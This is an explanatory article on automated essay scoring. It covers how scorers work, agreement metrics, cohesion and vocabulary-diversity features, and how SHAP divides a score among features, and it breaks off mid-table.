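# Explaining automated essay scores with SHAP and LIME: which features drive a score and whether teachers can trust it

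## How essays are scored by machine and what explaining a score means

Automated essay scoring (AES) uses software to score essays. It dates back to 1966 and Ellis Page's Project Essay Grade, which predicted a human rater's score from surface properties such as word count, sentence length and punctuation. Current scorers range from descendants of that program to large language models, and many give a score without a reason. SHAP and LIME are general methods for explaining a model's output after it has been produced. Both attribute parts of the output to parts of the input, so a teacher might read that frequent connectives (words such as "because" and "however") raised a score and a narrow vocabulary lowered it.

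Machine scores now count in large examinations. According to ETS's *Teacher Frequently Asked Questions for TOEFL iBT Enhancements* (2026), an AI engine scores the writing section of the TOEFL iBT, an English test for university applicants, from 21 January 2026. ETS still uses human ratings to train and check the engine. *CRASE5 for ACT Writing Technical Report* (Wood, Nam and Li, 2026) reports that ACT, which runs an American college admission test, has used an engine since 2022 for one of the two ratings on some of its essays, and proposed a new version, CRASE5, for use from September 2025.

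Texas uses machine scoring on a larger scale. Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* counts 9.69 million written responses on that spring's state reading and language tests, about 72% of them scored by the engine alone. Menchaca (2026), in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, reports that schools requested 64,489 human rescores of reading responses in spring 2026, up from 21,620 the year before. More than 13,300 scores went up, and computers had originally given 58% of those, which is below the engine's 72% share of all responses in 2024. These figures can't show whether the engine grades better or worse than humans, because schools choose which scores to contest and the engine passes doubtful cases to humans.

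### One essay, three scorers

Suppose a student hands in 600 words arguing that school should start later in the morning.

A feature-based scorer first turns the essay into a row of numbers. Each number is a feature, meaning a measurable property of the essay, such as its word count or its connectives per 100 words. CRASE5 computes 39 of them. A regression then maps the row to a score. In the simplest version the map is a weighted sum,

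$$\text{score} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_kx_k,$$

where the $x$'s are the feature values and training picks the weights $b$ that bring the sums closest to the scores human raters gave. Anyone can look up the weights and redo the sum by hand.

Most modern versions are more complex. CRASE5 uses gradient-boosted regression, which adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. ACT trained it on 8,862 essays. For the essay on school hours, it would return a decimal such as 3.589, which cut-offs would convert to a whole number from 1 to 6. A person can still read all 39 feature values, but no feature has a single weight. In *Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring*, Plasencia-Calaña (2025) trained boosted models for up to 100 rounds, with trees three levels deep. In such a model, the effect of one more connective on the score depends on which branches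 the essay's other features lead to. A feature-based model can therefore still be hard to interpret, and SHAP is commonly applied to boosted trees.

A fine-tuned transformer takes the text itself as input. A transformer is a neural network that represents each word using the words around it as context, and fine-tuning means taking a network already trained on general text and adjusting it on essays with human scores. Software splits the essay into tokens (words or pieces of words), the network converts each token into a long list of numbers, and a final layer turns those lists into a score. In *Empirical Comparison of Encoder-Based Language Models and Feature-Based Supervised Machine Learning Approaches*, Wang, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained several such models on 17,307 essays scored from 1 to 6. They cut the input at 512 tokens, the usual limit for this type of model, so the 600-word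 essay would lose its conclusion before scoring began. A person can see where the text was cut, the score, and the probability the model gave to each alternative. But the model computes the score using more than a hundred million adjustable weights, and none of them is labelled with a feature such as "connectives".

A large language model (LLM) may score essays without any training on scored essays. Plasencia-Calaña prompted GPT-4o-mini to act as an expert evaluator, gave it a rubric and the essay, and specified the format of the answer. The LLM returns text containing a score and, if the prompt asks for one, a rationale, which is a written justification of the score. This gives a person far more to read than the other two scorers do, but the computation is no easier to see, because the LLM is itself a transformer, only much larger.

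LLM scores can be quite steady. *iRULER* (2026) ran GPT-4.1 five times on each essay and found a typical spread of 1.7 points on a 100-point total. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, collected 65 studies and found that agreement between LLM and human scores ranged from none to nearly perfect, depending on the model, the task and the essays.

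### Holistic and trait scores

Any of these scorers can produce a holistic score, one number for the whole essay, or trait scores, separate numbers for separate qualities. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), Texas essays earn up to 3 points for the development and organization of ideas and up to 2 for language conventions. The two scores are not fully independent, because an essay with 0 for ideas automatically gets 0 for conventions.

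Asking for trait scores one at a time can also improve a weak scorer. In *How Far Can Sub-3B Open Language Models Go in Zero-Shot Essay Scoring*, Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2026) tried this with four small LLMs and rescaled the trait scores to fill the available range. All four then agreed more closely with human raters.

Trait scores partly explain a total score by showing, for example, that a student lost points on conventions, but they don't explain the trait scores themselves. The scorer also may not judge the rubric's traits separately. Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, examined 25 LLMs on responses from a Taiwanese college English test. For each trait, they found a direction in the model's internal activity that separated good essays from copies damaged on that trait alone. They then pushed the activity along that direction and measured the change in score. If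 a model judged grammar separately, pushing along the grammar direction should have had the largest effect on an essay with damaged grammar. Its advantage over pushing along another trait's direction was only about 2% of the effect. These were base models, without the extra tuning that scorers in real use usually get, so the result may not apply to those scorers. It is still a reason not to assume that a rubric line for grammar produces a separate judgment of grammar.

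### What agreement measures

The standard measure of how well a scorer matches human raters is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). *DSBench* (2024) reproduces the definition from an essay-scoring contest on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions:

$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{chance}}}, \qquad D_{\text{observed}} = \sum_{h,m} w_{hm}O_{hm}, \qquad D_{\text{chance}} = \sum_{h,m} w_{hm}E_{hm}, \qquad w_{hm} = \left(\frac{h-m}{N-1}\right)^2.$$

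Each $D$ is a total penalty for disagreement, $N$ is the number of possible scores, and $O_{hm}$ is the number of essays that the human scored $h$ and the machine scored $m$. $E_{hm}$ is the number expected if the two sets of scores were unrelated. It equals the number of essays the human scored $h$ times the number the machine scored $m$, divided by the total number of essays. The weight $w$ grows with the square of the gap between the two scores, so on a 1–6 scale a one-point gap has a penalty of 0.04 and a five-point gap has a penalty of 1. The agreement statistic is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

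Because the differences are squared, a two-point miss counts four times as much as a one-point miss. Suppose a human scores ten essays on a 1–3 scale, giving three 1s, four 2s and three 3s, and the machine matches eight of them, for 80% exact agreement. If its two misses are a 2 in place of a 1 and a 2 in place of a 3, the top of the fraction is 0.5, the bottom is 2.5, and QWK is 0.80. If they are a 3 in place of a 1 and a 1 in place of a 3, the top is 2, the bottom is 3, and QWK falls to 0.33.

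*Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) follows a common convention that treats QWK values from 0.6 as substantial agreement and values from 0.8 as almost perfect. The same paper warns that QWK shifts with the distribution of scores and the choice of scale, and that its fixed penalty for a gap between two scores may not match what that gap means under the rubric. Testing companies usually want a QWK of at least 0.70 between machine and human before they use a scorer. CRASE5 scored well above that on ACT's "Ideas and Analysis" trait, reaching 0.85 with each human rater, while the two humans reached 0.83 with each other.

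QWK doesn't show what the scorer responds to, because it is calculated only from two sets of scores, not from the essays themselves. A scorer can agree with human raters by using any feature that tracks quality in the test essays, and length tracks it very well. Nguyen and colleagues used length alone to score essays on eight writing tasks from ASAP, a public benchmark of student essays. This reached an average QWK of 0.523, which counts as "moderate" agreement, compared with 0.769 between human raters and 0.388 for the best of their small LLMs.

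To find out what moves a score, someone has to change the essay and score it again. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, cite an earlier test in which copying out a response twice moved a transformer's scores by 0.93 points on average, on a 1–6 scale. When they ran the same test on their own LLM-based scorer, which rates short answers for skills such as collaboration, the average score fell from 3.11 to 2.82 on a 1–5 scale. Their scorer had matched human raters about as well as the raters matched each other, but they could not have predicted from that agreement how it would treat padding.

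Agreement between automated and human scores can also hide a difference in method on the essays where that difference matters. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) found that automated systems outperformed human raters on every measure for French certification exams. On the hard essays, where raters disagreed among themselves, the systems still relied on linguistic features, while the humans seemed to use other information as well.

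### What counts as an explanation

Some scorers, such as those that use a short weighted sum, need no separate explanation because the calculation itself explains the score. In *Interpretability from the Ground Up*, Kim, Hardy and colleagues (2025) argue for designing scorers this way, so that a person could carry out or correct each step. They report that in a 2023 US government challenge on scoring open-ended mathematics answers, several entries came near human accuracy, but none met the criteria for interpretability.

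SHAP and LIME take the alternative approach of explaining scores after the fact. They take a finished scorer as it is and calculate attributions, the shares of a score that belong to particular features or pieces of text. This works even on scorers whose inner workings nobody can read, but it raises the question of fidelity, or how closely the explanation matches the scorer's behavior. Kim and colleagues also object that lists of feature importance don't let anyone inspect the intermediate steps or redo one of them.

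A local explanation accounts for one essay's score, while a global explanation accounts for the scorer's behavior over many essays. The two can differ without either being wrong. For example, spelling errors might be the strongest influence on scores across 5,000 essays, but if the essay on school hours has an average number of them, spelling will have barely moved its score from the average. A teacher who tells this student to work on spelling because it strongly influences scores overall is misapplying a global explanation to a single essay.

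Readers can also easily confuse an account of the scorer's behavior with a justification of the grade. "Connectives added 0.3 points" may be an accurate account but a poor reason to award 0.3 points. "The essay states a clear position and supports it with two examples" may be a good justification even if the scorer's computation had nothing to do with positions or examples. This confusion is easy to make with LLM rationales because the same model produces both the rationale and the score. Kim and colleagues treat these rationales as a standard case of unfaithful explanation, citing evidence that a model's stated reasoning often fails to reflect how it reached its answer. An attribution can be a better explanation because it exposes a flaw in the scorer. If length drove the score, for example, a faithful method should report length.

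### Trust, reliance and what people need

Papers on the subject often give trust as the reason for explaining scores. Plasencia-Calaña, for example, writes that explainability can increase trust and ease adoption. Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by asking people how much they believe the system. Appropriate reliance concerns people's decisions instead, and means accepting the machine's score when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting a wrong score is over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is under-reliance.

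Suppose a machine scores 80 out of 100 essays correctly. A teacher who sees only the scores accepts 60 of the correct ones and 10 of the wrong ones. When explanations are added, the same teacher accepts 76 correct scores and 18 wrong ones. The teacher would probably report more trust on a questionnaire, and makes 78 sound decisions instead of 70, but catches only 2 of the machine's 20 errors, down from 10. An experiment that measured only trust or only total accuracy would not show this drop in caught errors.

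Human raters don't always agree on the right score for an essay. ACT's two raters gave the same "Ideas and Analysis" score to 68% of essays and were a point apart on nearly all the rest. Anyone measuring reliance on machine scores therefore has to decide how large a gap counts as an error.

People also want different things from an explanation. A student with a high-stakes grade wants to know that it is fair and to have grounds for contesting it if it looks wrong. On a practice essay, the student wants to know what to change. Test developers have mostly global questions. Kim and colleagues describe them as wanting to check that the scorer picks up evidence of the skill the task is meant to measure, and to find parts of it that treat some groups of students differently or drift as the test population changes.

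Teachers want explanations that refer to the rubric. Plasencia-Calaña makes this point about essay evaluators generally, and Kim and colleagues add that educators need evidence that a scorer's features cover the rubric's criteria. A teacher with one essay and one machine score also has to decide whether to accept the score. An attribution of +0.3 for connectives describes one of the scorer's features, not a rubric criterion, so the teacher has to work out what, if anything, it indicates about organization.

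## How connectives, pronouns and vocabulary variety are measured

To make sense of an attribution for connectives, a teacher also needs to know what the software counted as a connective. Most measures of cohesion (the visible links between parts of a text) start from simple counts like this one, and so do most measures of lexical diversity (how varied the vocabulary is). A three-sentence text is enough to show how they work:

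> Maria waited for the bus. The bus was late, so she read her book. However, she stayed calm.

The text has 18 words, 15 of them distinct, because "the", "bus" and "she" each appear twice.

Researchers usually get such counts from ready-made tools. *Coh-metrix* (2004) introduced a program of the same name that computes over 200 measures of cohesion, language and readability. Georgia State University's *Coh-Metrix Advanced Overview* lists connectives, shared words between sentences and lexical diversity among its categories. The Suite of Automatic Linguistic Analysis Tools (SALAT) consists of several programs, including TAACO, which measures cohesion with more than 150 indices, according to SoLET Lab's *TAACO*. Kyle, who maintains the suite's website with Scott Crossley, also lists TAALED for lexical diversity, TAALES for how advanced the words are, and TAASSC for sentence structure. Kumar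 and Boulanger (2020), in *Explainable Automated Essay Scoring*, used the suite to compute 1,592 numbers for each of their Grade 7 stories.

Some researchers write their own versions instead. Hemenway and Wolfe (2026), in *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, built 61 features for school essays, mostly using spaCy, a general-purpose text-analysis library. Several of these are simplified forms of the standard measures, so two features with similar names may be calculated differently.

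### Connectives and pronouns

Connective density is the number of connectives per 100 words:

$$\text{connective density} = 100 \times \frac{\text{number of connectives}}{\text{number of words}}.$$

The software compares the text with a list of connective words and phrases. In the text about Maria, it should find "so" and "however", which is 2 connectives in 18 words, or 11.1 per 100 words. Each type of connective has its own list and its own density. Causal connectives include "because", "so" and "therefore", temporal ones include "then" and "meanwhile", and contrastive ones include "but" and "however". The text has 5.6 causal and 5.6 contrastive connectives per 100 words, and no temporal ones. TAACO also has a class for additive connectives such as "also", and it separately classifies connectives as positive or negative.

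Matching words against a list doesn't separate connectives from other uses of the same words. "For" can introduce a reason, but in "waited for the bus" it is a preposition. A program that only matched words against a list containing "for" would count three connectives in the text and report 16.7 per 100 words. "So" also has more than one use. It links two clauses in "so she read her book" but strengthens an adjective in "so late". The second version of TAACO separates such uses with a parser, a program that identifies each word's grammatical role.

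Density is also unstable in short texts. One extra connective adds more than 5 points to the density of an 18-word text but only about 0.17 points to that of a 600-word essay.

The pronoun ratio is usually the number of pronouns divided by the number of words. In an 18-word text whose pronouns are "She", "her" and "she", the ratio is 3/18, or 0.17. A program that classed "her" in "her book" as a determiner, like "the", would report 0.11. TAACO also compares pronouns with nouns. The same text has four nouns, so its pronoun-to-noun ratio is 3/4, or 0.75.

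Pronouns count as a sign of cohesion because they usually refer to something the text has already mentioned. This reasoning works for "she" and "it" but less well for "I", which needs no earlier noun. A personal story may have a high pronoun ratio because the writer is its main character. TAACO therefore reports first-, second- and third-person pronouns separately, and a scorer that uses only the total loses that information.

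### Overlap between sentences

Repeated words also link sentences. Hemenway and Wolfe measure this with the Jaccard overlap, which divides the number of distinct words two sentences share by the number of distinct words in the two together:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Maria's first two sentences contain 12 distinct words and share two of them, "the" and "bus", so their overlap is 2/12. The second and third sentences also contain 12 distinct words but share only "she", so their overlap is 1/12. The mean is 0.125. Software normally compares lemmas (dictionary forms), so that "wait" and "waited" match. Using lemmas doesn't change the result for this text, as long as the software treats "she" and "her" as separate lemmas.

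Half of the overlap between the first two sentences comes from "the", which is unrelated to their topic. Some indices therefore compare only content words, such as nouns, main verbs and adjectives. The first pair then shares "bus" out of six content words, the second pair shares nothing, and the mean falls to 0.083. Other indices record only whether a pair has any word in common. The text then scores the maximum of 1 if all words count and 0.5 if only content words do. All of these measures are reasonable, so a teacher who reads that "overlap" lowered a score needs to know which one the scorer used.

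Sentence length affects the Jaccard version too. If two sentences each have 20 different words and share two of them, their overlap is 2/38, or 0.05. Maria's first two sentences also share two words, but they are shorter, so their overlap is 0.17. A student who combines short sentences into longer ones can lower the value of this feature without removing any link.

Exact matching misses links between related words. If one sentence mentions a bus and the next a coach, a reader sees the connection but the Jaccard overlap doesn't change. TAACO deals with this partly by using WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms. Its second version also uses word vectors, which are lists of numbers learned from the company words keep, in this case in about 219 million words of American newspapers and magazines. The program adds up the vectors of the words in each sentence and compares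 the two sums, $u$ and $v$, by the angle between them:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

Sentences about similar things tend to get values nearer 1, even if they share no words. Word order doesn't affect the sums, so "the dog bit Maria" and "Maria bit the dog" count as identical.

Researchers call links between neighboring sentences local cohesion. The same calculations applied to paragraphs measure global cohesion, for example whether a conclusion reuses words from the body. The two can differ a lot in one essay, and human raters respond to them differently.

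### Type-token ratio and the problem of length

The oldest measure of lexical diversity is the type-token ratio (TTR). Tokens are all the words in a text and types are the distinct ones, so

$$\text{TTR} = \frac{V}{N},$$

where $V$ is the number of types and $N$ the number of tokens. For the text about Maria it is 15/18, or 0.83.

The ratio falls as a text gets longer because writers keep reusing common words. It is 1.00 after Maria's first sentence, 0.86 after the second and 0.83 after the third. Michael Covington, who helped devise a replacement, calls it "a badly conceived statistic" in slides on Covington Innovations, and points out that a 2,000-word text doesn't have twice the vocabulary of a 1,000-word text. Longer essays also tend to score higher, so a scorer may appear to penalize varied vocabulary when a high ratio mostly reflects that an essay is short.

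Early corrections for text length divided the number of types by the square root of the number of tokens, or took the logarithm of both counts before dividing. *Tool for the Automatic Analysis of Lexical Diversity (TAALED)*, the SALAT program's documentation on PyPI, advises against both methods because their results still vary with length. Three newer measures handle length differently.

**Moving-average type-token ratio (MATTR)** slides a window of fixed size through the text one word at a time, computes the TTR inside each window, and averages the results. For a window of $n$ words,

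$$\text{MATTR} = \frac{1}{N-n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{N-n+1}\frac{V_i}{n},$$

where $V_i$ is the number of types in window $i$. With a window of 10, the text about Maria has nine windows, containing 8, 8, 8, 8, 9, 10, 9, 9 and 9 types. They add up to 78 out of a possible 90, so MATTR is 0.87. The sample text supplied with TAALED shows how much difference the method makes. It has 276 words and a plain TTR of 0.55, but the TTR of its 50-word windows stays between 0.72 and 0.86 and averages 0.79.

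An essay's MATTR value depends on the window size. TAALED uses 50 words by default, while quanteda.textstats' *compute_mattr* (2024), a function for the statistical language R, uses 100. Two papers can therefore correctly report different values for the same essay. Covington (2007), in *MATTR User Manual*, suggests 100 words or fewer for detecting repetition and a larger window for judging the size of a writer's vocabulary.

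**HD-D** uses random samples in place of windows. Its name comes from the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. Suppose someone draws $n$ words at random from the text. A type that occurs $f$ times appears in the sample with probability

$$p_f = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-f}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}}.$$

The sum of these probabilities over all types is the expected number of types in the sample, and dividing it by $n$ puts it on the same scale as TTR. The usual sample is 42 words, which is longer than Maria's text. With a sample of 10, each of the 12 words that occur once has a probability of 0.56, and each of the three that occur twice has a probability of 0.82. The sum is 9.12, so HD-D is 0.91. This is higher than MATTR because the repetitions of "the" and "bus" are close together. A window that covers that part of the text includes both copies of each word, while a random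 sample often includes only one.

**MTLD**, the measure of textual lexical diversity, is roughly the number of words a writer can produce before the TTR drops to a fixed level, normally 0.72. The basic version has four steps:

1. Start at the first word and update the TTR after every word.
2. When the ratio falls below 0.72, count one "factor" and start again from the next word.
3. For any words left over at the end, add a part of a factor, equal to $(1-\text{TTR})/(1-0.72)$.
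4. Divide the total number of words by the number of factors.

In Maria's text the ratio drops to 5/7, or 0.71, at the second "bus", which completes one factor. The remaining 11 words include 10 types and add 0.32 of a factor, so MTLD is 18/1.32, or 13.6. If the count runs backward from the last word, the ratio never falls below 0.72, and MTLD is 30.2. The text is too short for this measure. Some variants depend less on the starting point because they begin a new count at every word.

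### Which diversity measure to trust

The TAALED documentation on PyPI recommends MATTR and the basic MTLD for texts of at least 50 words and advises more caution with HD-D. Bestgen, in *Estimating Lexical Diversity Using the Moving Average Type-Token Ratio (MATTR)*, argues for HD-D instead when the aim is a single value for a whole text.

Bestgen objects that MATTR doesn't give all words equal weight. The first word of a text falls in only one window, the second in two, and so on, while a word in the middle falls in as many windows as there are words in a window. Bestgen showed the effect with an artificial 200-word text in which 48 words occurred once each and another occurred 152 times. Moving the block of 48 from one end to the middle raised MATTR from 0.18 to 0.34, even though the vocabulary hadn't changed, while HD-D stayed the same.

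Students don't write like that, so Bestgen also looked at 180 texts by learners of Italian. Words that occurred only once were more common at the beginning and end of some texts, and in the middle of others. The conditions for the bias therefore exist in real writing, but this comparison doesn't show how much the bias changes real MATTR values.

The objection matters for school essays because they are short. The stories Kumar and Boulanger studied averaged 171 words. With a 50-word window, the first 49 and last 49 words of a story that long count for less than the rest, and together they make up 57% of it. MATTR also misses any repetition more than a window apart, such as a phrase in the introduction that comes back in the conclusion. The documentation's caution about HD-D looks weak for texts above the 50-word minimum, since the documentation cites a test on 4,542 learner essays in which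 the correlation between HD-D and length was only 0.064. HD-D seems better for describing a whole short essay, and MATTR for finding passages where the writer repeats words.

### Where measurement fails

All of these features can go wrong before any scorer uses them, and the errors are most likely in weak or very short writing.

The version of HD-D that Kumar and Boulanger used returns zero for texts of fewer than 42 words, because it can't draw its sample. A text with no variety at all would also get zero, so the scorer can't distinguish the two cases. A 41-word answer that never repeats a word has an HD-D of 0, and adding one more new word raises it to 1, the maximum. Near that boundary the feature measures length, and in Kumar and Boulanger's scorer these zeros pulled down the scores of very short essays. Hemenway and Wolfe's simplified MTLD has a similar boundary at 10 words. Recording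 such values as missing would be safer than using zero.

Misspellings affect several features at once. Suppose Maria's second sentence began "The buz was late". A program that treats "buz" as a new word counts 16 types in 18 words, so the TTR rises from 0.83 to 0.89 and the vocabulary looks richer. The overlap between the first two sentences falls from 2/12 to 1/13 because "bus" no longer matches, which makes the text look less connected.

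TAALED's documentation recommends dropping misspelled words during preprocessing so that they don't inflate diversity. That hardly helps in this case, because removing "buz" also removes a repeated word, leaving 15 types in 17 words and a TTR of 0.88. Correcting the spelling would restore the true value, but software may guess the wrong word. Kumar and Boulanger found fragments such as "R" and "whe" in one very weak story and asked whether their tools had counted them as vocabulary.

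Parsers have trouble with broken sentences because they are designed for grammar that struggling writers often don't produce. In that same story, the software failed to recognize "my finger" as the object of "broke", and it found no grammatical errors or sentence fragments. A reader who saw only the feature values would have thought the grammar was clean. Missing punctuation also distorts overlap measures. If Maria's text had no periods, a program might treat it as one sentence, with no neighboring sentences to compare.

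A pronoun count doesn't depend on whether the reader can tell whom a pronoun refers to. If the first sentence were "Maria waited with Anna for the bus", readers couldn't be sure who read the book or whose book it was. The text would still contain three pronouns, and the ratio would fall only from 0.17 to 0.15, because of the two added words.

Feature names can also mislead. Hemenway and Wolfe caution that some of their labels overstate what the features measure. They calculate "average word frequency" from word length, without any data on how common the words are. Their "cohesion strength" combines the overlap between neighboring sentences with the number of sentences, so a longer response can get a higher value without being any better connected. Someone who reads that "cohesion strength" raised a score could easily think the essay earned credit for cohesion when it earned it for length.

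### Cohesion and coherence

Even a perfect count of visible links would leave open whether the text makes sense. Coherence is how well the ideas hang together for a reader, and it depends partly on what the reader already knows. Consider a second text:

> Maria waited for the bus. The bus was red, so she sold her book. However, she was tall.

Every sentence is grammatical and connects visibly to the one before, but the color of a bus is no reason to sell a book, and being tall doesn't contrast with selling one. The features barely register the problem:

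| Feature | First text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| Connectives per 100 words | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| Pronoun ratio | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Mean overlap of adjacent sentences | 0.125 | 0.174 |
| Type-token ratio | 0.83 | 0.78 |

The nonsense scores as the more cohesive of the two on the overlap measure. A student could get the same effect in an essay by adding "therefore" and "however" to sentences that don't follow from or contrast with anything.

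Sentences can also be coherent without these signals. In "The bus broke down. Maria arrived with wet shoes", the sentences share no words and contain no connectives or pronouns, yet most readers understand that Maria had to walk, probably in the rain. Readers who know the subject can fill such gaps themselves, but others may need the writer to spell out the connection. Whether an extra "because" improves an essay therefore depends partly on who is reading it, and human raters of student essays are usually skilled readers who need few such signals.

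## How SHAP divides a score among features

An automated scorer combines the connective count with many other features, so a teacher who knows how software counts connectives still can't tell how the count affected a score. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides the difference between an essay's score and a starting score among the features. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases SHAP on a rule from game theory, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing a joint payoff among the players who earned it. SHAP treats the features as the players and the difference in scores as the payoff.

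### A scorer with three features

Consider an invented scorer with three yes-or-no features. L is 1 for a long essay, C is 1 for an essay with frequent connectives, V is 1 for an essay with varied vocabulary, and each is 0 otherwise:

$$\text{score} = 3.0 + 1.0L + 0.2C + 0.4V + 0.4LC.$$

The last term adds an extra 0.4 when a long essay has frequent connectives. An essay with none of the features scores 3.0 and an essay with all three scores 5.0, which leaves 2.0 points to divide. Vocabulary accounts for 0.4 of those points. The 0.4 from the last term is harder to assign, since neither length nor frequent connectives would add it alone.

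SHAP's solution is to start from the essay with no features, add them one at a time, and note how much the score rises at each step. It repeats this for every possible order and takes the average:

| Order of adding | L | C | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, C, V | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| L, V, C | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| C, L, V | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| C, V, L | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| V, L, C | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| V, C, L | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
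| Average (SHAP value) | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The joint 0.4 goes to whichever of L and C comes later in the order. Each comes later in three of the six orders, so each gets an average of 0.2 from it.

The general formula gives the same result without listing every order:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the SHAP value of feature $i$, $F$ is the set of all features, and $S$ is any set of features that doesn't include $i$. The term $v(S)$ is the score with only the features in $S$ present, so the square brackets hold the amount that $i$ adds to the score when it joins $S$. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. There are $|S|!$ ways to arrange the features before $i$ and $(|F|-|S|-1)!$ ways to arrange those after it, out of $|F|!$ orders.

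For connectives, $S$ can be empty, {L}, {V} or {L, V}, which gives

$$\phi_C = \tfrac13(0.2) + \tfrac16(0.6) + \tfrac16(0.2) + \tfrac13(0.6) = 0.4.$$

The attributions then add up to the score:

$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \phi_1 + \phi_2 + \dots + \phi_M,$$

where $f(x)$ is the scorer's output for essay $x$, $M$ is the number of features, and $\phi_0$ is the base value, the score before any feature is known. For the invented scorer this is 3.0 + 1.2 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 5.0. Attributions can also be negative. Kumar and Boulanger give an example with a base value of 3.76, the mean of all predictions, and five features: 3.76 − 0.46 + 0.10 − 0.63 − 0.54 + 0.23 = 2.46. The features together put that essay 1.30 points below the mean.

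### Why this rule and not another

Lundberg and Lee justify the rule with three properties. They represent the essay as $x'$, a row of $M$ ones and zeros that records which features are present. They write $z'$ for any such row, $f_x(z')$ for the score when only the features marked 1 in $z'$ are present, and $z'\setminus i$ for $z'$ with feature $i$ set to 0.

- Local accuracy: $f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i x'_i$. The base value and the attributions add up exactly to the score.
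- Missingness: if $x'_i = 0$, then $\phi_i = 0$. A feature that is missing from the input gets no credit or blame.
- Consistency: write $\Delta_i f(z') = f_x(z') - f_x(z'\setminus i)$ for the amount that feature $i$ adds under scorer $f$, and $\Delta_i g(z')$ for the same amount under another scorer $g$. Whenever $\Delta_i g(z') \ge \Delta_i f(z')$ holds for every possible row $z'$, it must also hold that $\phi_i(g,x) \ge \phi_i(f,x)$. If a change to the scorer makes a feature add at least as much as before in every combination, its attribution can't fall.

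For example, if the developers of the invented scorer raised the last coefficient from 0.4 to 0.8, the SHAP value of connectives would rise from 0.4 to 0.6. By definition, consistency compares one feature under two scorers and doesn't rank two features under the same scorer. Kumar and Boulanger describe it differently, as a guarantee that a more important feature always gets a larger value than a less important one.

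*Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) gives a counterexample to Lundberg and Lee's theorem that only Shapley values have all three properties. A rule that adds the features in one fixed order, with no averaging, also has them. This rule lacks symmetry, which Lundberg and Lee had called redundant. Symmetry requires equal attributions for two features if adding either one to any set that contains neither gives the same score. If the scorer were 3.0 + 0.4LC, adding L and then C would credit connectives with the whole 0.4 and length with nothing, although the two are interchangeable. Van Batenburg proved that Shapley values are the only solution once symmetry is added and the conditions cover only the features present in the input.

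The thesis also reports an error in the theorem's printed formula. In one small example, the formula gives attributions that sum to 1 instead of 2. The formula given above, which appears earlier in the same paper, is correct. Neither error affects the SHAP values of the invented scorer, but they are a reason not to copy the theorem as printed.

Lundberg and Lee also tested whether the Shapley rule matches people's sense of fair credit. In one story, three men won $5 because the best of them answered five questions correctly, while the others answered four and none. The Shapley division is $3, $2 and nothing. People's answers to this and a similar puzzle agreed much more closely with SHAP than with the rival methods. This supports SHAP as a way of sharing credit, but the puzzles had only two or three inputs and a scoring rule that people could understand, so the result doesn't show that people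 can interpret attributions for a scorer with hundreds of features.

### An attribution is not the effect of an edit

The attribution of +0.4 for connectives is an average of two effects. Adding frequent connectives to an essay with no other feature would raise its score by 0.2, from 3.0 to 3.2, while removing them from the full essay would lower its score by 0.6, from 5.0 to 4.4. A teacher who reads +0.4 as the number of points this essay would lose without connectives would therefore underestimate the loss.

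The losses from removing features separately also don't add up to the loss from removing them together. Removing length from the full essay lowers the score by 1.4 and removing connectives lowers it by 0.6, but removing both lowers it by 1.6 rather than 2.0, because the two separate losses both include the same joint 0.4.

*Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) points out that a single number per feature merges the feature's own effect with its effect in combination with others, and proposes SHAP interaction values, which report the two separately. For the invented scorer, the values would be 1.0 for length alone, 0.2 for connectives alone, 0.4 for vocabulary alone and 0.4 for length and connectives as a pair. A teacher could then see that connectives matter more in long essays. The drawback is the number of values to read, since a scorer with 39 features has 741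 pairs.

Real edits change several features at once. Deleting connectives, for example, also shortens the essay and may alter its vocabulary measures, so only rescoring the edited essay shows how the score changes.

### What "absent" means

In the invented scorer, an absent feature had the value 0. Real essays always have a word count, and most scorers can't run with a value left blank, so SHAP software calculates $v(S)$ by filling in the absent features with other values, usually taken from reference essays.

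Zero is a poor default reference value because no real essay has zero words, and for some features the meaning of zero depends on an arbitrary coding choice. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, illustrate this with a model that uses height, weight and gender. With zeros as the reference, being male gets an attribution of 0 if the data code male as 0, and −10 if they code it as 1, although the two models make identical predictions. Using averages solves this problem for a weighted sum, but the average of a yes-or-no feature is a value that no real case has. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) also warns that one fixed replacement can create unrealistic inputs and misleading attributions.

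The more common approach is to use many reference essays. Suppose the invented scorer's reference set has four equally common types of essay. The table explains the same 5.0 essay against each type in turn:

| Features of the reference essay | Its score | L | C | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L, C and V | 5.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| L and V | 4.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| C only | 3.2 | 1.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
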